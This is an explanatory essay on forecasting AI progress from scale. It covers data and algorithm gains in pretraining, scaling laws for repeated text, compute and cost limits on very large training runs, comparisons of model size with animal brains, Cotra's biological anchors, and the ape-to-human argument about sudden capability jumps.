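Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of better text and better models on progress in pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They could not use loss because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data.

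At 10¹⁹ operations, the improvement in text had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and the improvement in models had the same effect as using 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a 2019 result with about 1/44 of the compute.

The text had changed a great deal over those years. The 2019 collection had about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, researchers were drawing on much more of the web and training separate programs to select the pages that would improve a model most.

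These experiments used a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10²⁶-operation model, and Patel and Han give a reason why careful selection may matter less for a model that large. A small model can't store much, so poor text crowds out good text, while a large model has room for both. Strict selection also leaves less text, and a developer who runs out has to repeat the same pages many times, which can do more harm than including mediocre ones. The factor of 12 is good evidence that scaling laws shift when the text changes, but weak evidence of how far they would shift for a leading model.

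### Training repeatedly on the same text

A large enough model will run into a shortage of training text, even if low-quality text is included. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations has about 0.9 trillion parameters and uses 18 trillion tokens. With a thousand times the compute, it would have 29 trillion parameters and use about 580 trillion tokens.

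A developer who can't find that much text can repeat it, but a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else, which is called overfitting. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, propose a scaling law for this situation. It keeps the three terms of the Chinchilla formula but counts repeated tokens as part of the data, and it adds a penalty for overfitting:

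P × (R − 1)ᵈ × (N/Uᵍ)ᵏ

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of times the model passes over them, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants. The penalty is zero for a single pass and grows with the number of passes and the size of the model. A last term lowers the loss to account for averaging the predictions of several models.

Earlier laws for repeated text predict that, beyond some point, more compute raises the loss. Vegesna and colleagues at the company Q Labs argue that those laws were fitted with weight decay held fixed. This setting pulls parameters back towards zero during training, which discourages memorising. When they increased it along with model size and the number of passes through the text, the loss kept falling. Their rule for choosing such settings gave a loss within 0.01 of the best possible at 16 times the compute used to fit the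 rule.

They then extended the law to 5 trillion tokens of text and 10²⁹ operations. The best use of that compute would be a group of models totaling around 1.75 quadrillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as the Chinchilla rule gives for that much text. With the same compute and unlimited text, the Chinchilla rule gives a model with 29 trillion parameters. So two systems trained with 10²⁹ operations, a thousand times more than 10²⁶, could differ 60-fold in size depending on how much text their developers had.

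The larger figure is too uncertain to plan around. Some of the experiments behind it used only 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of 5 trillion, and a test at 16 times the compute is weak evidence for an extrapolation that long. But the work makes it less likely that a shortage of text would completely stop loss from falling.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

So far we have assumed that an improved method saves a fixed share of the compute, but the saving can depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which a network uses only some of its parameters for each token. Using this design might help as much as having 1.1 times the compute in a training run of 10²⁰ operations, and 4 times the compute in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher with little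 compute would see a 10% advantage and might not bother with it.

Different exponents are enough to produce this effect. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls in proportion to 1/C⁰·⁰⁸ with an old method and 1/C⁰·¹⁰ with a new one, where C is compute as a multiple of some small experiment. The two methods tie in the small experiment, where C is 1. When C is 100,000, the old method reaches a loss that the new one reaches at 10,000, with a tenth of the compute. If the new method also had a small fixed disadvantage, it would do worse than the old one in the small experiment but still do better at the larger scale.

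In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main inventions of that period from a small network one at a time, they found that most had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the inventions they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate effects would give 21.7. Even with generous allowances for changes they did not test, they could account for less than a factor of 100.

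They found most of the rest by comparing networks of different sizes. Before 2017, language models were often LSTMs, networks that process text in order and carry a summary forward. Almost all current models are transformers, which can use any earlier token directly. In the experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023, gives early transformers a 352-fold advantage.

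Switching to Chinchilla's split between parameters and text also helped more at larger scales, and contributed another factor of 3.7 at that budget. All the other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360 times, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

The exact multiples are somewhat uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 comes from extending two fitted lines over several orders of magnitude, and a small error in either exponent would change it a lot. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The direction of the effect is more certain, because the gap between the two designs widened within the range the team measured.

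Patel and Han's finding that text mattered more than models is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' results. Patel and Han's comparison starts in 2019, when GPT-2 was already a transformer, so it leaves out the switch to transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues found mattered most. Both studies find only modest gains from later changes to the network, at least in small models.

Scale-dependent methods make forecasting harder in two ways. First, the next important method may already exist but look unremarkable because nobody has tried it in a large enough model. Second, yearly figures for progress in methods partly reflect growth in compute. Davidson gives another invented case, in which a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the methods appear to have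 improved by a factor of about 3.3. If the company tried the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, it might find a factor of only 2.5.

Davidson thinks the distortion is small when companies compare models a few months apart, but it could be large in a forecast that assumes methods will keep improving at the historical rate after compute has stopped growing.

### Most of Anthropic's models in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations

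According to Anthropic's disclosures of 4 December 2026, most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were the most capable available, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases much less. Kaplan's article attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, which has driven most of the growth in abilities in recent years, as 机器之心 reports. Kaplan adds that a developer might be able to stay among the leaders without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

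Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who worked with Kaplan on the first scaling laws, disclosed the same thing on social media. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that progress could keep speeding up even if training runs don't get much larger, as AI takes over more of the research on methods.

Outsiders' estimates had generally been too high. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, who follows AI hardware closely, replied that he had estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models and now thinks several of them used fewer than 10²⁶. The word "most" allows exceptions, and Nesov suspects that Anthropic's larger Fable models used more.

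This is a serious problem for forecasts based on compute alone. The compute estimates they use are wrong, and even with the right figures, the relationship between compute and ability changes as methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a rate Toby Ord has used. After six years, a run of 10²⁶ operations would achieve what takes 729 times as much compute today. That would come close to matching the thousandfold larger system without anyone building a larger one. Laws in California and New York that use 10²⁶ operations to identify the most advanced models have the same weakness, and Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵.

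Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest instead that progress in methods could slow down if training runs stopped growing. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Gundlach and colleagues studied pretraining up to 2023, while Kaplan also counts later gains, some from reinforcement learning. Kaplan also says that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments and for generating training data. A company's total use of compute can grow several times over while its largest training run stays the same size.

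### Could anyone build it?

Suppose a developer wanted to train a model with 10²⁹ operations, a thousand times 10²⁶. The hardware needed can be roughly estimated from Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Training with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 of these chips and 40 megawatts of power. Training with 10²⁹ in the same time would take about 29 million chips and 40 gigawatts, which is more than the average electricity demand of the United Kingdom.

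Nobody has a site like that. The largest training sites of 2026 draw about one gigawatt, which on H100s would be enough for about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, or 25 times 10²⁶. The remaining factor of 40, to reach 10²⁹, could come from chips that do four times as much work for the same electricity, a run twice as long (200 days) and five times as much power (five gigawatts). For comparison, Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, planned for January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations.

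Money is a tighter limit. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the smaller run costs about $140 million and the larger one $140 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of about $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. If one run could take a tenth of a company's annual compute budget, Anthropic would need to spend $1.4 trillion a year on compute to afford the larger run. If its spending kept growing fourfold each year, it would reach that level in about two and a half years, or it could afford the run sooner if compute became cheaper.

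But fourfold growth can't last much longer than that. Five years of it would take Anthropic's spending to $40 trillion a year, more than the annual output of the United States. Smaller investments are already causing concern. In the interview *Dylan Patel*, the chip analyst Patel (2026) expects total capital spending on AI to exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade and discusses whether the borrowing could set off a debt crisis.

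The supply of chips limits growth to a slower pace than any one company's spending does. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes a little over seven years. Leading developers can grow faster for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. But Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most compute together already had somewhat less than half of the world's total, so as a group they could at most slightly more than double their share.

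On these figures, a training run of 10²⁹ operations is out of reach in 2026 but looks possible in the early 2030s, if investment holds up and a developer is willing to put a large part of its compute into one model. Finding 580 trillion tokens is a separate difficulty, because a larger budget does not create more human writing. Developers already use AI-generated text to extend their supply, but Patel and Han did not test how well that works, and they consider it a crucial open question. The developer of such a model would probably depend on generated or repeated text, so scaling laws fitted to fresh text would be the wrong ones for predicting the model's loss.

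## Can an AI system be judged by comparing its size with an animal's brain?

A model's size relative to an animal's brain is a poor guide to its abilities. GPT-3 has fewer connections than a mouse brain but can write a passable news article. Much newer models can do research mathematics but still get visual questions wrong that most people find easy. Brain comparisons have been more useful for estimating how much computing power human-level AI might need, but the estimates span several orders of magnitude.

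Brains and neural networks both consist of many simple units joined by connections that change with learning. This similarity seems to imply that a model with as many connections as a small animal's brain should be no cleverer than that animal, and that a model the size of a human brain should match a person. If so, a forecaster could predict the abilities of a model a thousand times larger by finding an animal with a brain of that size.

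### Counting connections

Nerve cells, or neurons, pass signals to each other across junctions called synapses. The nearest equivalent of a synapse in a neural network is a parameter, because both affect how strongly one unit influences another.

Counts of the neurons and synapses in brains are rough. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives a honeybee worker about 810,000 neurons, and *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries* gives 960,000. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives a mouse brain 75 million neurons in 420 cubic millimetres, with nearly a billion synapses per cubic millimetre in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. If the rest of the brain were as densely connected, a mouse would have about 400 billion synapses. Common estimates for a human start at 100 trillion synapses, and *The Human Connectome* gives ten times that.

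| System | Neurons | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.8 to 1 million | about 1 billion synapses |
| GPT-2 | | 1.5 billion parameters |
| GPT-3 | | 175 billion parameters |
| Mouse | 75 million | about 400 billion synapses |
| PaLM | | 540 billion parameters |
| Largest model in Ivanov's comparison | | 1 trillion parameters |
| Human | 80 to 86 billion | 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses |

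GPT-2 has about as many connections as a honeybee's brain, and GPT-3 has less than half as many as a mouse's. Yet people could barely tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones, so a small number of connections doesn't limit a model to what a small animal can do. Having a similar number also doesn't give a model the animal's skills, since neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3 could steer a body through a maze, which bees and mice do well.

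It's harder to test whether a model the size of a human brain would match a person, because no leading model is known to have 100 trillion parameters. Even for 10²⁹ operations, the Chinchilla rule gives a model with only 29 trillion parameters. Q Labs' scaling law for scarce text, however, leads to a number above the highest estimate for a human brain.

### Parameters, synapses and operations per second

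One synapse, the junction between two neurons, could be worth several parameters, because its strength can change from moment to moment, while a parameter stays fixed once training ends. The receiving neuron may also do further processing before it sends a signal. But a synapse could be worth less than one parameter if the brain needs many synapses to do reliably what a computer does with one exact number.

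The number of parameters also doesn't determine how much computation a network does. An image-recognition network typically reuses the same parameters at every position in the picture. Mixture-of-experts models leave most of their parameters unused for any one token.

Operations per second measure how fast a system works, so they depend on the hardware as well as the model. GPT-3 needs about 350 billion operations per token. At 50 tokens a second, it performs 1.75 × 10¹³ operations per second. On slower chips that produced 5 tokens a second, the figure would be a tenth as large, but the model would give the same answers.

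### How much computation does a brain do?

The most thorough estimate is in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to imitate the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. For synapses, the calculation is

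number of synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

The low estimate is 10¹³ operations per second, based on 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.1 signals a second per synapse and one operation per signal. The high estimate is 10¹⁷, based on 10¹⁵ synapses, one signal a second and 100 operations per signal. Calculating when each neuron fires also takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, given about 10¹¹ neurons and between 100 and a million operations per second for each.

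The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts it less, partly because nobody is sure what the visual cortex does besides recognising things.

The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than that many operations a second. Carlsmith finds the bound fairly persuasive but not conclusive. He only briefly discusses the last method, which infers computation from how much information travels around the brain.

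Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* mentions an estimate that, by one definition, the synapses alone perform at least 10¹⁷ operations per second, but warns against taking the analogy with digital computers literally.

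If 10¹⁵ operations per second is right, three of Nvidia's H100 chips could supply them. Even 10¹⁷ would take only about 250 chips, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. But Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough with the right software. Three chips running a weather model do as many operations but can't hold a conversation, and the right software may be very hard to create.

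### From a brain to a date

Earlier forecasters, such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, tried to predict when computers would equal the brain's computing power. Their comparison leaves out training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. In Carlsmith's example, an image-recognition network needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but took about 10¹⁹ to train.

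In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made a forecast that took into account the compute needed to train an AI system. Cotra assumed that a transformative system, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would need roughly as much computation to run as a human brain. Cotra then estimated the compute needed to train it, using several comparisons that became known as biological anchors. One anchor was the computation that a brain does while a person grows up. Others assumed a model about the size of a brain, trained on tasks that take anywhere from seconds to years. The largest was the computation done by all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors and projected when a developer could afford enough compute, given trends in spending, chip prices and methods.

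The forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), an account of the debate that followed.

The anchor based on growing up comes to about 10²⁴ operations, assuming a brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second for thirty years, or about a billion seconds. PaLM's training used 2.5 times as many in 2022, and PaLM did not match an adult. But Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude, so the lifetime total could be anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶.

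Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find a new way to build AI well before the 2050s, which would make calculations about the existing one irrelevant.

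Defenders replied that the anchors were meant only to narrow the range of dates. If known methods would probably work with some very large amount of compute, the year when that much compute becomes affordable is a rough latest date, and a better method would only make that date earlier.

This reply is partly right, because when compute grows exponentially, a large error in an anchor becomes a small error in the date. Suppose that effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more operations, grows about tenfold a year. An anchor that is ten times too high makes the forecast only one year late. If training compute rises in proportion to the compute needed to run the model, the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's range amount to four years. Under the Chinchilla rule, by which a larger model also needs proportionally more text, they amount to about eight. But the argument depends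 on growth continuing. If growth stopped before compute reached the anchor, the error in the date could be unlimited.

The forecast went wrong mostly in its assumption about how fast methods would improve, which had little to do with brains. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with later data and finds that those about spending and chip prices were close. But Cotra had assumed that better methods would make each operation about 1.3 times as effective every year, and the actual figure was about 3. That assumption rested mainly on one study of image recognition, and Cotra had said at the time that this part of the model had received the least thought.

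Together with some smaller errors, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes almost 22 years at the expected rate and less than 12 at the actual rate. By 2022 Cotra had brought the middle estimate forward to 2040. When John Crox put the newer figures into a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, its middle estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

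Alexander thinks the choice of anchors turned out to matter little, but that doesn't show the anchors were right. Nobody has yet built a system that everyone accepts as transformative, so there is no measured amount of compute to compare them with.

### Honeybees against an image classifier

Cotra had supported the comparison with brains by arguing that image-recognition networks were about as good as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation. Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, tested this on one of the hardest things bees can do, learning to sort pictures into categories from very few examples.

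The bee results came from an experiment that Zhang, Srinivasan and colleagues published in 2004. A bee entered a maze and saw a sample picture, then flew to a chamber with four pictures, each with a tube beside it. Only the tube beside the matching picture led to sugar water. In training, the matching picture was identical to the sample. In the final test, it was a different picture from the same category, such as landscapes or star-shaped flowers. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

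Shor compared the bees with a small network that sorted low-resolution pictures into five categories after one example of each. The network was right 72.8% of the time. The bees were right 60% of the time with four options, which Shor estimated was equivalent to about 55% with five.

Shor estimated the bee's computation in three steps:

- With a million neurons, a billion synapses and Carlsmith's figures for human cells, the whole brain does about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ operations per second.
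- About a third of the brain handles vision and learning, which leaves roughly 4 × 10⁹.
- A bee takes perhaps five seconds to choose, so one choice takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations.

The network needed about 2 × 10⁷, a thousandth as many. If AI systems had the same advantage over people, a transformative system would need only a thousandth of a human brain's computation. In Cotra's model, that would move the middle estimate from about 2050 to 2035, but Shor advised moving it only to 2045.

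The factor of a thousand is very uncertain, because the five seconds are a guess and bee neurons may not work like human ones. The comparison also favours the network, which can only classify pictures, while a bee uses the same brain to fly, navigate and find food. One researcher who reviewed the work guessed that a fairer factor would be about 20.

The accuracy scores are also hard to compare. From where the bees made their choice, each picture probably looked as coarse as a 20-by-20-pixel image. They scored only about 60% even when the correct picture was identical to the sample, so poor eyesight may have limited them more than poor learning. Some bees may also have recognised the right picture but flown elsewhere.

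The bees were also better learners in one respect. They had practised only on matching identical pictures, with one picture from each category, yet they then matched new pictures by category. The network had first trained on a large collection of labelled pictures so that it could learn new categories quickly. The comparison therefore favours the network if one counts operations, but the bee if one counts examples.

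### A worm with a complete wiring map

Even a full map of a brain's connections, which holds much more information than a count of them, may not reveal what the brain does. Researchers have had such a map since the 1980s for *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. But *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* (2019) reports that the wiring alone can't predict how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour.

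*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023) compared three ways of predicting which neurons tend to be active at the same time in worms that are held still. The number of synapses between neurons was a poor predictor. A simulation that used the whole wiring map did better, though still fairly poorly. Measurements of how signals travel from one neuron to another gave the best predictions.

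According to *Connectomes* (2026), a review of research on brain wiring maps, these maps don't directly show whether a synapse excites or quietens the next neuron, or how strong its effect is, so anyone who simulates the brain has to infer both. They also leave out the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. By contrast, an artificial neural network's parameters and design describe it completely, so anyone with a copy of both can run the network and reproduce its behaviour.

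A model's parameters are much more informative than a map of an animal's synapses, but a count of either leaves out most of that information. Size is a better guide to ability when comparing systems that work alike, such as models trained with the same recipe or, perhaps, the brains of related primates.

### What people learn from less

People and language models also learn from very different amounts of text. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as many, and Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion.

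People and language models differ even more in their ratio of size to data than in the totals. The Chinchilla rule gives a model one parameter for every 20 tokens, while a person with 100 trillion synapses and 220 million words has about 450,000 synapses for every word. A scaling law fitted to models near the Chinchilla ratio can't be expected to describe a learner so far outside it.

Part of the difference is that people learn from seeing, touching and moving things as well as from words, and evolution has shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years. Cotra's anchors differ so widely partly because some count that evolution as training and others don't.

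### Hard for people, easy for models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people and found that tasks that were hard for one tended to be easy for the other. Comparing a model's size with an animal's brain would be a useful guide to the model's abilities if the same tasks were hard for both the model and the animal.

One benchmark has 544 questions that should be easy for anyone, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are in groups of four similar versions, and at least three of four people had solved the original question in each group. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had four tries at each version, they got all 16 answers right in an average of only 86% of the groups.

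About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, and longer reasoning did little to prevent these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, the share of question groups it answered perfectly rose from 55% to 97.5% for mathematics and manipulating symbols, but only from 67% to 70% for vision.

People were most accurate on the visual questions, where models were weakest, and least accurate on mathematics and symbols, where models were nearly perfect. Across 19 narrower types of question, the correlation between people's accuracy and models' accuracy was −0.64. Among these types, people did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right.

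Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the top models scored on the full set, so these results don't mean that the best models see worse than a typical person overall. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, so the test was bound to find weaknesses. But it does show that the weaknesses are in unexpected places. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's chart credits with solving a Millennium Prize problem, made at least one error in about 10% of the visual groups.

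The gap is wider when a question requires inferring something the picture doesn't show. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 522 questions about images and video clips, such as why a person stops running after a bus. People got 93.1% right, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. Without the images and clips, it got 6.6%, so it could not have answered many questions by guessing. The gap may not last, since GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, scored only 30.0%.

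### Judging a model by the task that shaped it

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, recommend starting from the problem that a system was shaped to solve. For a language model, that problem is mostly predicting the next word of internet text. They compare the odd weaknesses this produces to human back pain, which comes partly from walking upright with a body plan that evolved for four legs.

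"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that models would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where that should make no difference. One such task is decoding a simple cipher in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

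GPT-4 also did better at common tasks than at equally difficult rare ones. It did well at ciphers that move each letter 13 places but poorly at ciphers that move each letter 12 places. The 13-place ciphers appear on the internet over a hundred times as often. Tests designed for people would probably miss this weakness, because a person who can do one of these ciphers can do the other.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that such tasks are harder for language models, not that models can't do them. They mostly asked for answers without written reasoning, and allowing it would have raised the scores. The best models of 2026 make few mistakes on simple symbol tasks, but a small effect remains. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle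 after the researchers had changed its key condition.

This approach can help a forecaster guess which tasks a larger model will find relatively hard, but not how large the model must be to succeed at them. The forecaster also has to update the guess when training methods change. McCoy and colleagues left out the later stages of training because most of training was next-word prediction. Since then, developers have added much more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. By the same reasoning, these models should improve faster at mathematics and programming than at everyday inferences, such as why someone has stopped running after a bus.

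## Does the step from ape to human show that larger brains bring unforeseeable abilities?

The step from ape to human shows that a fairly small change in a brain can lead to abilities nobody would have foreseen. But human brains differ from ape brains in more than size, and writing appeared long after brains had reached their present size. The step also gives no reason to expect similar new abilities from any particular increase in the size of an AI system.

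People who expect surprises from larger AI systems often argue as follows:

1. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's and much the same structure.
2. An observer who knew only chimpanzees would not have foreseen writing or spaceflight.
3. So a modest increase in scale can bring abilities that smaller systems give no hint of.

The comparison of apes with humans is between two brains, so it avoids the problem of matching parameters with synapses. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* includes a version of this argument among the reasons to expect a sudden jump in AI. In that version, humans' success jumped, but their intelligence may or may not have.

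### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and a colleague developed a faster way to count the neurons in a brain, which involves turning the tissue into a liquid and counting the cell nuclei in it. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that brain weight increases with the number of neurons according to a different power law in each group of mammals. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy, because the neurons themselves are larger, compared with only 11 times as heavy for a primate brain.

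The primate law relating brain weight to number of neurons was derived from nonhuman primates. It predicted 93 billion neurons for a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms, and the count for humans was 86 billion. A rodent brain of that weight would have only 12 billion. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel gives a predicted count of 28 billion for the chimpanzee, about a third of the human number. The human brain weighs nearly four times as much as the chimpanzee's.

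The number of neurons in a human brain can be predicted from the brains of smaller primates, much as a large model's loss can be predicted from smaller models. But neither prediction indicates what the larger system can do.

The wiring of human and chimpanzee brains is less similar than their neuron counts suggest. *Dendritic morphology of pyramidal neurons in the chimpanzee neocortex* compared neurons from four areas of the cortex in both species. In all four, the branches that receive signals were longer and more divided in humans.

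Researchers also disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning, came to make up a larger share of the brain in human evolution. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* gives its share of the cortex as nearly 30% in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. But a study described in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) found that the region's share of neurons had not grown.

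Apes and humans are therefore a much less controlled comparison than the eight GPT-3 models, because they differ in wiring as well as size.

### Elephants, whales and crows

Before anyone had counted an elephant's neurons, Herculano-Houzel worked out what the rodent and primate laws would predict. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, then counted the neurons of one adult male African elephant. Here are the predictions and counts, in billions of neurons:

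| | Rodent law | Primate law | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, whole brain | 12 | 93 | 86 |
| Human, cortex | 2 | 25 | 16 |
| Human, cerebellum | 10 | 61 | 69 |
| Elephant, whole brain | 23 | 241 | 257 |
| Elephant, cortex | 3 | 62 | 5.6 |
| Elephant, cerebellum | 21 | 159 | 251 |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. They may help control the trunk. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* reports that African elephants, which pinch objects with the tip of the trunk, have a relatively larger cerebellum (by about 15%) than Asian elephants, which wrap the trunk around objects.

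The primate law came within 7% of the elephant's total neuron count, but only because two large errors partly cancelled out. It predicted eleven times too many neurons in the cortex and far too few in the cerebellum. According to Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, the brains of elephants' small relatives, such as the golden mole, scale much like those of rodents. That was a reason to expect few neurons in the elephant's cortex, but not to expect so many in its cerebellum.

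Herculano-Houzel had suggested that the total number of neurons might be enough to explain human intelligence, and had predicted that humans have more than any other animal. After the elephant count, she and her colleagues pointed instead to the cortex, where humans have about three times as many neurons as the elephant. That is plausible, since the cortex is central to language and planning, but it is easier to find a measure that puts humans first when the ranking is already known. Even this measure may not put humans first. Using a different counting method, Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, almost twice as many as humans.

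Crows and parrots, by contrast, have small brains and impressive abilities. Some crows make hooked tools to pull insects out of holes. In 2016, Olkowicz and colleagues found that birds' neurons are small and densely packed. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, but the part that corresponds roughly to the cortex has about 1.2 billion neurons. A capuchin monkey's cortex has about as many, but its whole brain weighs 52 grams. The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75-gram brain but only 0.3 billion neurons in its cortex.

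Predicting an animal's abilities from the size of its brain requires knowing which measure of size matters. Ranking animals by brain weight, total neurons or neurons in the cortex gives three different orders, and researchers have chosen between these measures by looking at animals whose abilities they already knew.

### What Yudkowsky concludes from human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses human evolution to argue that an AI able to improve itself could become far more intelligent very quickly. But he thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning it lies in how their brains process information. Natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so he argues that if enlarging an early ancestor's brain fourfold had been enough to produce a human, it would probably have happened much sooner.

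He concludes only that large gains in intelligence don't always take a hundred times the hardware. Our ancestors' brains grew about fourfold over some five million years while their algorithms improved, and the result was a species that could go to the Moon.

He also argues that better algorithms made larger brains more worthwhile. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let an animal do the same thinking with a smaller brain. If extra thinking were of little use, the brain should shrink to save energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so the extra thinking must have been worth the energy. In the same way, people may spend more on lighting after lamps become more efficient, because each unit of light is cheaper. Some improved AI methods, such as the transformer, similarly give a larger advantage at larger scale.

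A forecaster cannot use this evidence to calculate how much ability a given increase in size will bring. Yudkowsky says that brain sizes are of very little use for quantifying this, and that there is no fixed amount of hardware at which human-level intelligence appears. His argument is about how much a change in design can achieve, so it only partly supports the claim that scale brings surprises.

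### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop methods for training models from human feedback, wrote an influential reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. Christiano argues that chimpanzees are bad at science and technology because evolution was not selecting for either. Simple changes might have made them much better at both, but would have done little to help them survive.

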